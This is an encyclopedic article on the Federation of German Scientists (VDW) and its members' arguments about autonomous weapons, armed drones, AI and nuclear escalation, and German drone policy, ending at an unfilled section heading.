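# The Federation of German Scientists (VDW) on autonomous weapons and military AI

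## The VDW and the weapons in question

The Federation of German Scientists (Vereinigung Deutscher Wissenschaftler, VDW) is an association of researchers from all disciplines who are concerned with the effects of science on society. It is based in Berlin, has around 400 members, and works on peace and security, climate and sustainability, the economy, and digital technology. Nuclear physicists founded it in 1959, and nuclear disarmament was its first subject. Some of its members now also write about the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), including weapons that can find and attack a target with no person involved.

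### From the Göttingen declaration to the association

In the spring of 1957 the West German government under Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted to equip its young army, the Bundeswehr, with tactical nuclear weapons. Adenauer publicly played them down as a kind of extended artillery. On 12 April eighteen leading nuclear researchers published a declaration against the plan in West German newspapers. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, treats Adenauer's slip as the trigger. The text became known as the Göttingen declaration because many of the signatories had ties to the university town of Göttingen. They included the Nobel laureates Otto Hahn, Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker.

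All five helped found the VDW in West Berlin on 1 October 1959. By the VDW's own account, it had two American models, the Federation of American Scientists and the Society for Social Responsibility in Science. (The Society's German branch, which dates from 1965, merged with the VDW in 2022.) The physicist Götz Neuneck, who now chairs the association, gives a slightly different account. According to Neuneck (2018), Weizsäcker, Heisenberg, Hahn and others formed a German group of Pugwash, the international conferences of scientists on arms control, on the sidelines of a physicists' meeting in 1957, and the VDW was one of the consequences. On either account, the association grew out of a protest against one particular weapon by people who understood how it worked.

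The VDW's 1959 statutes, whose aims appear in its *our history*, make fairly clear what the founders meant by the responsibility of scientists. Scientists should be aware of how their work affects society. They should study the problems that science and technology create, help bring them before the public, and point out every form of misuse. They should also advise decision-makers, but only on matters that scientific knowledge and methods can deal with. A last aim is to defend the freedom of research and the free exchange of its results. Much of this reflects Weizsäcker's optimism. In a remark the VDW still quotes, he suggested that a science that creates dangers can also find ways to avoid them.

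The limit on advice matters for the weapons discussed below. Scientists can study how often a sensor mistakes a tractor for a tank, but a physicist has no more authority than anyone else on whether a machine may kill a person at all. VDW members who answer that second question are also arguing as citizens.

### How the VDW works today

Neuneck chairs the board. The undated list of officers in the VDW's *our organization* still names Ulrike Beisiegel as co-chair, but the imprint of the VDW's *Veranstaltungsnewsletter Herbst 2026* (2026), from August 2026, lists Neuneck as the only chair. Edelgard Bulmahn, a former federal minister for education and research, also sits on the board, as the VDW's *Veranstaltungsnewsletter Juni Juli 2026* (2026) shows. The climate researcher Hartmut Graßl chairs the advisory board, and Maria Reinisch runs the office as managing director.

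Members do most of the VDW's specialist work in standing study groups, which publish under their own names. According to the VDW's *study groups*, these groups produce statements, policy briefs, books and events, while smaller project groups take up new topics and can grow into study groups. Two study groups are relevant to military AI. "Peace and European Security" (the VDW also writes "European Security and Peace") has existed since 2017 and deals with arms control, the war in Ukraine and the European order. "Digitalization and Technology Assessment" issued a first statement on the ethics of AI in 2018 and published a book on AI in 2025. The two groups have also worked together on AI and war.

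Members can also write for the VDW's newsletter and blog. The *Newsletter 1 2026* (2026) invites them to submit blog posts of about 1,500 words, which appear under their own names. The posts do not share a single position. On 13 March 2026, the blog published a piece by Hans-Jochen Luhmann on the demand to abolish war as an institution and another by Wilfried von Bredow, who declared in his title that a "jolt in thinking" is of no use and that even what seems necessary can be out of reach.

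The VDW is linked to Pugwash, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, largely through Götz Neuneck. He was deputy director of the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH until 2019, according to Pugwash's biography, *Götz Neuneck*. The VDW's recruiting leaflet, *Weil Wissenschaft Verantwortung trägt* (2026), lists him as chairman of the VDW, its delegate to Pugwash, and chair of the Pugwash Council, the main governing body of the conferences. The Council elected him in 2024. The VDW's peace study group meets every month and forms the core of the German Pugwash group, according to Neuneck's *Jahresbericht 2024 des Pugwash-Beauftragten der VDW* (2025).

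### Who speaks for the association

With so much overlap, it is easy to mistake one person's view for the association's. The best illustration is a dispute about missiles.

On 10 July 2024, during the NATO summit in Washington, the American and German governments announced that the United States would station conventionally armed ground-based missiles and cruise missiles, with ranges of 460 to 3,000 kilometres, in Germany from 2026. The peace study group replied on 19 August. The English text of its reply, the VDW's *The responsibility of science* (2024), first objects that the two governments decided without public discussion and that a bare reference to a gap in NATO's capabilities did not justify the step. Its main argument is that Russian leaders who feared losing their nuclear forces in a surprise attack might misread events in a crisis and act first. From Germany, the missiles could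 hit strategic targets in western Russia, including missile bases, in some cases after a very short flight. The group also expected Moscow to move more nuclear-capable missiles westward and to aim more of them at Germany, the only ally due to host the new weapons.

It did not call for an outright refusal. It asked the government and parliament for an open debate with a proper threat analysis, and it urged Berlin to seek talks with Washington and Moscow. It wanted a verifiable successor to the INF treaty, the agreement on land-based intermediate-range missiles that lapsed in 2019, and an extension or interim replacement of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear arms. (New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the same group published a warning about the consequences.)

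Neuneck signed the missile statement for the study group and gave his title as chairman of the whole VDW. His name is followed directly by a caveat that the authors differ on a few individual points and that the declaration is therefore "not a fully authorized consensus". The statement is the work of the group's thirteen named members, not VDW policy, and it does not indicate which points they disagreed on. The German version, VDW (2024), also refers to a longer individual analysis by one of the thirteen, the retired colonel Wolfgang Richter.

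A statement from the VDW's circle can therefore have four kinds of author, and they carry different weight.

The VDW speaks as an association in general texts such as its statutes and its *mission statement*, which commits it to independence and non-partisanship. The mission statement mentions recommendations to policy makers but sets out no procedure for members to adopt them jointly. A study group speaks for its members, though the missile statement shows that it may do so only approximately.

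Individual members speak for themselves, whatever offices they hold. Under the bylaws Pugwash quotes, its Council members take part "ad personam" and represent no government, organisation or national group. Neuneck's editorials for the VDW are harder to attribute. In the VDW's *Newsletter 3/2025* (2025) he wrote that German scientists were under growing pressure to take part in military research, and that an open and free science is not compatible with it. He signed the editorial together with the office. Even so, it is safest to credit such a statement to Neuneck as chairman, since nothing in the editorial indicates that the members decided on it.

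Speakers at VDW events are the furthest removed from the VDW's own positions, and what they say there does not become its policy, whether they are generals or critics of the Bundeswehr. In November 2025 the two study groups held a conference in Berlin with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation on peace and security in the age of AI. The VDW's announced speakers included Brigadier General Volker Pötzsch, Gabi Dreo Rodosek of the Bundeswehr's university in Munich and Angela Kane, a former UN official. The meeting was meant to bring researchers together with politicians, soldiers and people from internal security, according to Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung's *Knowledge Transfer on Peace and Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

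### From armed drones to autonomous weapons

Public debate often uses the word "drone" for several kinds of weapon. Dahlmann and Dickow, in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Berlin research institute SWP, suggest asking which functions a machine takes over from a person, because nobody has clearly defined degrees of autonomy. For this purpose, an attack has four steps, each performed by a person or a machine: detecting an object, identifying it, selecting it as a target and attacking it. The American military's cycle for moving or fleeting targets has six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), with legal approval in the "target" step, just before the strike.

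Suppose that the object is a truck with an air-defence radar, standing at the edge of a village.

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons, and a remote human operator decides when to use them. The best-known example is the American MQ-9 Reaper. Its crew sits in a ground station, possibly on another continent, and watches a target such as a truck through the aircraft's camera. The crew works out what the target is and how close it is to houses, then decides whether to fire. Much of the flying is automatic and the missile steers itself after launch, but people make the decisions at every step.

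A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who formally decides. The Israeli military has used one called Gospel to propose targets in Gaza. Here the software might search through aerial images and intercepted signals, find the truck, label it as a radar and put it on a list. An officer approves the entry, and an aircraft or an artillery crew carries out the strike. Although the software is not a weapon, Dahlmann and Dickow regard such systems as the more awkward problem because they filter the data before any person sees it. An officer with a list of ten targets may be unable to tell why the truck is on it or what the software left out.

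A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Israel Aerospace Industries builds one called Harop, which can stay in the air for hours. In its operator-controlled mode, Harop sends video to a soldier, who identifies and confirms a target, such as a truck, and can still break off the dive if a child comes into view. Harop can also home in on radar signals by itself, so whether a person controls the attack depends on the mode in use.

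An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. At the United Nations the usual term is "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS). Harpy, an older munition from the same manufacturer, fits the definition. Soldiers choose the area and the types of radar before launch. Harpy then searches for a matching signal and dives into the source. No one is watching by then, so no one would notice if the truck carrying the radar had moved next to a school. Harpy is also a loitering munition, since that term describes how a weapon flies and not who picks the target.

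| | Detect | Identify | Select | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone (Reaper) | Crew, through sensors | Crew | Crew | Crew fires, missile steers itself |
| Decision-support system (Gospel) | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes, officer approves | Crew of a separate weapon |
| Loitering munition (Harop, with operator) | Machine searches, operator watches | Operator | Operator | Machine dives, operator can stop it |
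| Autonomous weapon system (Harpy) | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The scale is uneven, since decision-support software does more of the finding and identifying than a Harop under an operator's control, although the Harop is the one that explodes. Yet much of the international debate concentrates on the last two columns, selection and attack, which the International Committee of the Red Cross calls the "critical functions". Dahlmann and Dickow object that this leaves a broad grey area, because one part of a network may in effect decide who dies while another delivers the explosive, which makes it unclear who is responsible. This problem underlies the demand for meaningful human control, which requires that a person understand each use of force and be able to decide on it and stop it. An officer's approval does not meet that standard if the officer cannot judge what the software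 proposes.

Weapons can also move along the scale, and Dahlmann and Dickow list several pressures towards greater autonomy. A remotely piloted drone usually has to abandon its mission when the radio link fails, but an autonomous one does not. As the number of sensors grows, they produce more data than people can look through. An army facing machines that react faster than humans also has a reason to use such machines itself. Dahlmann and Dickow add that many of the components come from the civilian market, which makes export controls and inspections very difficult. They note that machines already select and engage targets in air defence, but in simple and clearly structured surroundings, unlike a village street.

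Supporters of preventive arms control want to limit autonomous weapons before armies deploy them widely. The main forum for this has been the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols that restrict or ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

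## The VDW's case for binding limits

The case rests mainly on two texts. In a 2018 policy paper, VDW members called for a ban on autonomous weapons through the CCW. In a book chapter written in 2021, Götz Neuneck gave fuller reasons for limits but doubted that a ban on autonomy as such would work. The VDW appears to have issued no statement choosing between the two positions.

### The call for a ban in 2018

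In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on dangers from new technology, held a conference on AI at Asilomar in California. The conference produced 23 principles for AI research and use. Principle 18 states in one sentence that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should not happen.

In June 2018, eight members of the VDW's research team on digitalisation reviewed the Future of Life Institute's AI principles in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger et al., 2018). They objected that principle 18 contains a warning about an arms race but no ban on autonomous weapons and no idea of how to prevent the race. They also complained that military uses of AI did not even set off a "prohibition reflex". However, they credited the institute for showing a "shock" video about the weapons at the UN talks in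 November 2017.

The team argues briefly that autonomous weapons endanger their own users as well as the enemy, because they lack ethical behaviour and can go astray. Several states were already developing them, and the team believed that some of these weapons stood on the border with North Korea. It also worried about attacks well below the level of open warfare, such as the sabotage of vehicles or industrial plants. Such attacks were becoming cheaper and were very hard to trace.

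The team looked for a remedy in a paper that Germany and France had submitted to the first meeting of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. The team read the paper as proposing a political declaration as a first step towards a new CCW protocol. "This would in fact be a ban", the team wrote.

That reading is generous, because the team wanted a ban and the Franco-German paper it backed did not contain one. A political declaration is not legally binding, and a CCW protocol can restrict a weapon without banning it, as the protocol on incendiary weapons does. A Bundestag document describes the paper as promoting, among other things, more transparency and a code of conduct.

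It thought a ban would succeed only if all states concluded that even the users of autonomous weapons cannot control them safely. To show how far off that was, it cited Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory, who had called for a massive research effort on autonomous weapons, arguing that nothing else could react properly on a future battlefield full of networked machines.

Most of the paper is about "strong" AI, meaning AI with a general ability to learn and to develop by itself. Autonomous weapons appear near the end as a special case, but the general argument explains why the team sought a ban. It relies on the precautionary principle of EU law, under which a serious possible danger justifies protective measures before anyone can say exactly how likely or how large the harm is. To illustrate this, the team used the voting rule at Asilomar, where a principle needed 90% agreement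 to get onto the list, so a minority could block a restriction. The team argued that under a precautionary rule, the technology itself should need 90% agreement.

The team also looked at whether societies ever give up a technology, and named biological and chemical weapons among the few examples. Societies usually did so only after the harm had occurred, and in some cases other countries took advantage of the one that held back. The team conceded both points but did not accept them as an excuse for neglecting precaution. Elsewhere in the paper, it asked for AI law to include "prohibitions or moratoria", though it did not propose a moratorium on weapons in particular.

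The introduction presents the paper as the VDW's first statement on AI and says the association supports the warning, so the paper is closer to an association position than anything else on the subject. However, the recommendation on weapons appears in a chapter that opens with the research team's convictions, so it is safest to credit it to the eight authors.

### Neuneck's reasons for limits

Neuneck wrote a chapter on lethal autonomous weapons for *The World We Want to Live In* (originally *Wie wir leben wollen*), which Frank Schmiedchen, Kratzer and colleagues edited for the VDW. Schmiedchen had also led the team that wrote the 2018 paper, but Neuneck's chapter differs from that paper in its claim that autonomous weapons do not yet exist, or that nobody can yet distinguish them clearly from highly automated ones. He classes the Patriot air-defence system and landmines as automated and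 the British Brimstone missile as semi-autonomous. He gives no example of full autonomy, in which a machine takes over human mental abilities in planning and tracking targets.

The disagreement is largely about definition. The Harpy munition is autonomous by the usual UN test but falls well short of human mental abilities. A treaty based on that test would cover weapons that armies already own, while a treaty based on Neuneck's stricter test might not cover any weapons for years.

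His first reasons are legal. As people lose influence over individual attacks, it becomes harder to say who is responsible for them. The rules that protect civilians may get too little weight. They require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. Governments might also resort to force more readily, particularly to kill individuals in the name of fighting terrorism.

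The machines can fail too. Uncrewed systems already have a much higher risk of accidents than crewed ones, and an enemy can jam them, feed them false signals or hack them. A weapon that keeps learning after its release may behave in ways nobody predicted.

Neuneck is most specific about crises. Automated fighting moves faster and leaves operators less time to think, so an unreliable machine could cause an escalation that neither side wanted. But he also says drones may make a clash less likely to grow into full-scale war, because commanders get better information from the ground and can decide without fear. He does not say which effect is larger.

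Another argument for limits is the risk of arms races. If one state in a region gains an advantage from autonomous weapons, Neuneck expects its rival to buy its own or change its strategy. He also expects a race between drones and defences against them. Probably only a few states will have the most powerful systems for some time. But most of the hardware and software also has civilian uses and is freely available, so other governments and armed groups could arm commercial machines or copy captured ones. Neuneck cites a 2021 UN report that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked soldiers in Libya under autonomous control, but he notes that such a claim is very hard to verify without the drone itself.

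Neuneck thinks that a ban on a certain degree of autonomy is hardly achievable or verifiable on its own, because autonomy depends mostly on electronics and software. Two drones may look identical to an inspector even if only one can attack without an operator. He finds it easier to set concrete conditions for using such weapons or to require meaningful human control, though he admits that the features of such control are still unsettled.

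He still sees some room for prohibition. States have banned chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. He wants governments to examine when the laws of war would forbid autonomous weapons, and to use the existing duty to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, set out in Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions. As first steps, he suggests a common vocabulary and more openness about what armies are developing.

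In his view, the CCW talks deal almost entirely with the laws of war and neglect arms control in the older sense, which aims to prevent arms races and first strikes. He suggests that autonomous weapons could come under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which capped five classes of heavy weapons, or under New START where they have the features of strategic nuclear systems. These suggestions are now outdated, because the European treaty was already out of operation when he wrote and New START has since expired. His other proposals, stricter export controls and a permanent assessment of new military technology, do not depend on either treaty.

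### AI and nuclear war

For the VDW, given its history, the most serious danger is that autonomous weapons might make nuclear war more likely. Neuneck's chapter describes two ways this could happen. A state might send conventionally armed autonomous craft to find and destroy another's nuclear forces, or put nuclear warheads on uncrewed carriers. Even if no computer launched anything, either step could make a government fear that it would be unable to strike back after an attack, which is the ability that nuclear deterrence relies on. It would probably respond by modernising or enlarging its arsenal, and Neuneck thinks that further disarmament would then have no chance.

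Accidental nuclear war is a different danger, and it could begin with a warning system falsely reporting an attack. Such a system raises the alarm when a signal looks enough like a missile. A low threshold produces more false alarms, while a high one may miss a real attack. Better software can reduce both errors, but no threshold eliminates both as long as some harmless signals resemble missiles. Officers normally check doubtful signals against other evidence, but in a nuclear crisis they may have only minutes to do so.

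On 9 July 2025, the German Physical Society organised a symposium with the VDW in Berlin to mark 70 years since the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, in which eleven scientists warned of global nuclear war. Speakers and panellists discussed present nuclear dangers, new threats from AI, and ways back to arms control. One speaker was the computer scientist Karl Hans Bläsius, who has since published a book on AI and war. The VDW newsletter lists him but does not summarise his talk, so it gives no basis for attributing a particular claim about AI and accidental nuclear war to the VDW.

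The peace study group's February 2026 statement on the end of New START would have been an obvious place for such a claim. In the VDW newsletter's summary, the group warns of a new nuclear arms race and urges a return to arms control and confidence-building. The summary does not mention AI.

### What the premises support

The paper of 2018 and Neuneck's chapter contain five premises between them, though neither lays them out as a single argument:

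1. A machine should not decide to kill a person, and someone must answer for every killing.
2. Autonomous weapons may break the laws of war.
3. They speed up fighting and can escalate a crisis by mistake.
4. They lead to arms races and spread to more states and armed groups.
5. Scientists should warn of a danger before it is too late to stop it.

Only the moral claim in the first premise leads directly to a ban. If it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone, better software does not make it right. The VDW texts hardly develop this claim, though Bartosch and colleagues come closest. They doubt that ethical principles for algorithms can be enough, because an algorithm has no self that could experience pain or death. They also want a guarantee that AI can never harm a person. Taken literally, that would rule out a missile that uses image recognition even if a soldier picked the target,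 which goes much further than a ban on autonomous weapons. Neuneck asks whether machines may decide to kill an enemy, but he does not build an argument from human dignity. As for responsibility, a law could make the commander who releases a weapon answer for whatever it does, though this might be unfair if the commander could not foresee the result.

The legal premise depends on how well the weapons perform. If software could tell the radar truck at the edge of the village from a school bus more reliably than a tired crew can, much of the objection would no longer apply, at least for that task. In a critical review, IMI (2026), an anti-militarist information centre in Tübingen, quotes Bläsius himself as writing that autonomous weapons could be built to hit ever more accurately and cause ever less collateral damage. The international lawyer Vöneky (2020) pointed out in *Statement von Prof.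 Dr. Silja Vöneky für das Science Media Center Deutschland* that a state using autonomous weapons in an armed conflict must already obey the laws of war. The legal premise therefore supports testing, legal review and limits on where and when armies use the weapons, but it supports a ban only on those that cannot comply with the law.

Escalation is a better argument for a treaty, because a country that slows down its own machines does little to slow down its opponent's. The physicist Altmann (2019), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, which is not a VDW text, told a Bundestag subcommittee that the international debate paid too little attention to military stability. He had in mind two autonomous fleets that could start a war through a false alarm. To prevent such a war, both sides could agree to keep the fleets apart, or to require a human decision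 before either returns fire. They would not have to ban a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles.

Arms races and the spread of autonomous weapons are also reasons for an international agreement, such as a ban, limits on numbers or export controls. But a ban ends a race only if each side believes the other is complying. If Neuneck is right that inspectors can hardly verify autonomy, his own point weakens this argument for a ban.

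The duty to warn supports research and public debate but does not by itself favour any particular limit. It supports a ban only when combined with the precautionary principle of 2018, which puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapon. A defence ministry would reply, as Kott's argument suggests, that doing without autonomous weapons is also a risk if only they can react fast enough. Those writing a precautionary rule would then have to decide whose risk counts for more.

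The case for a ban rather than limits thus depends on a moral judgement and a choice about the burden of proof. Both go beyond the scientific matters to which the founders limited the VDW's advice. The members' expertise is more useful for assessing the claims about failure, escalation and spread, which mostly support regulation.

### The new book and the Berlin conference

The digitalisation study group returned to military AI in its open-access book *Künstliche Intelligenz und Wir*, which the VDW announced for October 2025. The chapter on the subject is *Künstliche Intelligenz im Militär* (Simon and Purper 2026). According to its subtitle, it deals with ethical implications and the role of *Innere Führung*, the Bundeswehr's idea that soldiers remain citizens with a conscience of their own. This concerns how an army should lead its people, and the title alone does not show that the chapter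 is a second call for a ban.

The VDW's Berlin conference on 13 and 14 November 2025 had a similar emphasis. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats, hosted it. The IT security company genua GmbH supported the conference, and the German Foundation for Peace Research contributed about 2,800 euros. The programme included Hannes Federrath of the University of Hamburg, as well as the general and the former UN official whom the VDW had announced.

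The announced topic was the responsibility of the state, business and science for securing peace and freedom in Europe. Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung, the peace research foundation, describes the aims more practically as national resilience, confidence-building, and scientific expertise that society, the security sector and the economy can use more directly. Experts from the security sector and peace research gave talks, and participants met in parallel workshops and discussed proposals in a plenary session.

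The VDW has published a report on the conference. Neither its notices about the event nor the foundation's account mentions a joint resolution or a call to ban autonomous weapons, so neither is grounds for citing the conference in support of a ban. A shared demand from these partners would have been surprising anyway. Four months later the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS) published *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* (Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the Bundeswehr must actively use AI, and develop it with industry, to deter an attack. Another KAS paper calls it undisputed in Germany that the country should use the opportunities of autonomous weapons as long as humans keep control, a position the VDW's team had disputed in 2018.

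### Military research at universities

In their 2025 newsletter editorial, Neuneck and the VDW office called open science incompatible with military research. They treated the pressure on German scientists as a departure from the *Zivilklauseln* (civil clauses), in which universities commit to research for peaceful purposes. The newsletter also referred readers to a blog post by VDW member Johann Behrens on research in Germany that can have both civilian and military uses.

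One objection is that civilian and military AI can hardly be separated. A team may train software to recognise vehicles in aerial photographs for traffic studies, but an army can use the same software to look for tanks. Helmut Schmidt University, the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg, lists a *1st Workshop on AI in Security and Defense* for October 2025, based on the observation that the same solutions serve civil security and defence. Neuneck's own chapter in Schmiedchen and colleagues supports the objection. He writes that nobody can ban the civilian technologies behind autonomous weapons, and that they become part of a weapon only when they are integrated into one.

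Even so, not all AI research is military. The workshop organisers add that security and defence have their own requirements, especially in ethics and cybersecurity, which call for tailored systems. Scientists can decline to develop such systems. The 2018 paper mentions some 60 researchers from 30 countries who called for a boycott of the South Korean institute KAIST because it was working with the arms company Hanwha. Neuneck cites the thousands of Google employees who opposed their company's part in Maven, a Pentagon project to identify and track people in images.

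The newsletter's claim is easier to defend if it is about openness. Researchers who are barred from publishing their results, or whose sponsor decides who may see them, are not doing open science, whatever the subject. That is a good reason for a university to refuse secret contracts, but not to refuse defence ministry funding for work anyone can read. To exclude that funding too, a civil clause has to rely on the purpose of the research, and with AI the purpose may become clear only after the researchers have published.

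## Armed drones and autonomous weapons in German politics

The VDW's clearest act on armed drones was giving its 2015 Whistleblower Award to Brandon Bryant, a former US Air Force drone operator. It presented the award jointly with the German section of the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms (IALANA). Bryant shared it equally with the molecular biologist Gilles-Eric Séralini, according to the press release, VDW and IALANA's *2015 Whistleblower Award* (2015). The organisers scheduled the ceremony for 16 October in Karlsruhe. Bryant gave evidence to a Bundestag committee in Berlin on 15 October.

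### The prize for Brandon Bryant

As a sensor operator, Bryant sat beside a pilot in a container in the United States and controlled the drone's camera and the laser that guides its missiles. He left the Air Force in 2011 and began talking to journalists in 2012. The jury explained its choice in VDW and IALANA's *Whistleblower Award* (2015).

The jury first credited him with contradicting the official picture of drone strikes as "precise and clean". He said crews mostly did not know who they were killing. The jury also cited press reports on "signature strikes", in which American forces attacked unidentified people because their behaviour fitted a pattern. One pattern was carrying a weapon, which many men in insecure parts of Pakistan do anyway.

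German intelligence agencies had given US authorities the phone numbers of terrorist suspects, and the German government maintained that a number was not exact enough to aim a strike. Bryant also described a device called Gilgamesh, which hangs under a drone and imitates a phone mast. The suspect's phone connects to it, and the system uses several such connections to locate the SIM card, to within a metre according to the jury. It does not locate the suspect, who may have lent the phone to someone else.

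His most important disclosure for Germany concerned Ramstein, the large American air base in Rhineland-Palatinate. The Earth's curvature prevents a single satellite from linking a pilot in Nevada with a drone over Pakistan, and a second satellite would add too much delay for aiming a missile. So the pilot's commands travel by fibre-optic cable to Ramstein and from there to a satellite, and the drone's pictures come back the same way. The jury concluded that the German government, by providing land and airspace, was "surely" aiding and abetting illegal killings.

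Three lawyers and two scientists, one of them Hartmut Graßl, signed these reasons. The association gave the award, but the legal argument is the jurors' own. They mentioned the broad opposition to autonomous weapons but did not call for a ban themselves.

Their material is still relevant to that debate. Firing a missile from Bryant's drone took two people, because the pilot could not fire until the sensor operator had switched on the laser. If the crew could not tell who was on the screen, human control was already weak even though the weapon was not autonomous.

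### Bryant's evidence and the Ramstein case

The Bundestag committee was investigating surveillance by the American intelligence agency NSA. Bryant testified that "every single piece of data" between aircraft and crew went through Ramstein, according to the committee's verbatim record, Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 67. Sitzung* (2015). He remembered two breaks in the Atlantic cable that cut the crews off from their drones until it was repaired, which he thought took 72 hours.

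He was just as clear that nobody steered the drones from Ramstein. He had spent about four hours there on his way to Iraq and could not describe its equipment. Most of what he knew came from briefings he had to give to high-ranking visitors. He is therefore a good witness on the relay but a weaker one on the jury's further claim that image analysts at Ramstein helped to define targets. For that claim, the jury relied on his online chats with analysts during quiet shifts and on press reports.

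In its defence, the German government cited repeated American assurances that nobody launches, controls or commands drone missions from Germany, according to dpa's report *Top German Court Allows US Air Base Facility to Support Drone Attacks* (2025). This defence did not depend on denying the relay, and Bryant's testimony is compatible with the assurances. The jury had already remarked that such statements might well be correct but avoided the real issue.

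On 15 July 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court decided a case brought by two Yemenis whose relatives had died in an American strike in 2012. The court found that Germany had not broken international law by failing to strictly monitor or prevent the attacks (Jones, *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case*, 2025), but held that Germany does have a duty to protect (DW, *US drone war*, 2025). The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supported the plaintiffs, replied that the court had failed to send a strong signal for international law (*No responsibility, no consequences*, 2025). The ruling went against the jury's view that Berlin had to act, but it did not contradict Bryant's account of the facts, and ECCHR calls Ramstein's central role undisputed.

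### The dispute over arming the Heron TP

German governments rejected autonomous weapons long before they could agree on whether to acquire remotely controlled ones. In their 2013 coalition agreement, which the jury quotes, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) promised to work for an international ban on fully automated weapons that take the decision to fire away from people. They also rejected illegal killings with armed drones, but promised only to examine carefully whether the Bundeswehr should have such drones.

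The same parties governed again from 2018. In their new agreement, they rejected autonomous weapons outside human control and said they wanted to *ächten* them worldwide, a verb that can mean anything from banning by law to condemning publicly. Hans-Jörg Kreowski, writing in FIfF-Kommunikation, the journal of a German association of computer scientists for peace, complained in 2020 that the government had not acted on this promise. He wrote that about 30 states supported a ban in the CCW talks but Germany did not.

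In *Kampfdrohnen!?*, Frey (2021), who also opposes armed drones, found the same contradiction. Foreign Minister Heiko Maas asked the UN in 2018 to help outlaw fully autonomous weapons before it was too late, while in Geneva Germany and France preferred a non-binding code or declaration. In Germany's defence, Frey writes that the United States and Russia were delaying a decision, and the CCW could not adopt a treaty against their will.

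The 2018 agreement postponed the decision on armed drones. The Bundeswehr would lease the Israeli Heron TP until a European drone was ready, and the Bundestag would decide separately whether to arm it after a detailed legal and ethical review.

On 2 July 2020, three SPD politicians set out their conditions for armed drones in a letter to the party's members of parliament. They wanted an explicit ban on extrajudicial killings, a categorical rejection of fully automated drones, and a binding, public concept for using armed ones. Every Bundestag mandate would have to mention the drones expressly. Operators would receive psychological support and would work in the country of deployment. The last condition looks like a response to the American practice Bryant had described.

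The Defence Ministry published its 21-page case for arming drones a day later. Its main argument was that armed drones would protect soldiers. If an unarmed drone sees a mortar crew setting up near a camp, it can only keep filming while the soldiers wait for a jet. An armed drone can respond at once, and an opponent who knows this may not attack at all. The ministry added that a drone can watch for a long time before anyone fires, so its operators can distinguish civilians from combatants better than the crews of other available aircraft. Commanders would release weapons in several stages and could break off an attack at any time, and none of the ministry's arguments requires a machine to choose a target.

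Kreowski objected that five drones at two locations could stop few attacks, that they would be useless against an opponent with air defences, and that their presence might provoke attacks. He also asked what the promise never to use autonomous weapons would be worth once somebody said that soldiers needed them for protection too. These points are reasonable, but his most striking claim, that enemy attacks had killed no German soldier in the previous ten years, was wrong. Insurgents in Afghanistan killed several in 2011 and another in 2013.

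After a Bundestag hearing on 5 October 2020, a majority for arming drones seemed likely. The Bundeswehr, CDU/CSU, the Free Democrats (FDP) and the far-right AfD supported it, the Greens and the Left opposed it, and the SPD was moving towards a conditional yes. According to a peace movement flyer, *Bewaffnete Drohnen und digitale Waffensysteme* (2021), the SPD refused for the time being in December because the promised appraisal was still outstanding.

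### The researchers' appeal of November 2021

The coalition talks between the SPD, Greens and FDP after the 2021 election were the next chance to influence the decision. On 1 November, researchers in AI and computer science sent the negotiators a public appeal, which FIfF-Kommunikation reprinted as *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021). The initiative came mainly from scientists at the University of Oxford, and several members of the computer scientists' association were among the first signatories.

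The appeal is not a VDW text and does not mention the VDW. The reprint has no list of signatories, so it does not show whether individual VDW members signed. The appeal is separate from a statement against autonomous lethal weapons from the same month that the AI section of the German Informatics Society lists among FBKI's *Statements of the Chapter*.

The researchers demanded that Germany stop arming the Bundeswehr's drones, work for an immediate halt to the spread of armed drones, and seek to outlaw both armed drones and autonomous weapons. Some of their reasons were familiar, such as the danger of escalation after a false alarm. They wrote that a machine "sees" a person only as a long list of numbers and does not understand what a life is worth.

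Their argument for including remotely controlled drones was more original. They wrote that a software update could make any modern armed drone fully autonomous, and that no one can prove whether the update has been installed. Governments can, however, decide not to arm drones, and other countries can check that they have kept to that decision. Arming is therefore the last stage at which control still works.

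This turns Neuneck's doubt about verification into a reason for a wider ban. If inspectors cannot see autonomy, a treaty should prohibit something they can see. But this would be a large concession, because a government would have to give up a weapon it could use lawfully in order to prevent one it says it does not want. The visible distinction is also less reliable than the researchers suggest. Frey, who shares their aim, notes that any drone system can now carry weapons, and a country could keep the missiles in a depot until it needed them.

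The negotiators did not follow the appeal. In their agreement later that month, they promised to allow armed drones during the parliamentary term, under binding conditions, to protect soldiers abroad. They also rejected lethal autonomous weapons "completely removed from human control" and promised to push for their international rejection. Küchenmeister, Brakel and Pletsch (2021), who had expected more after the election promises of the SPD and the Greens, objected in *New German “Traffic Light Coalition” Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action* that the text avoided the terms "legally binding" and "meaningful human control".

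### From armed drones to loitering munitions
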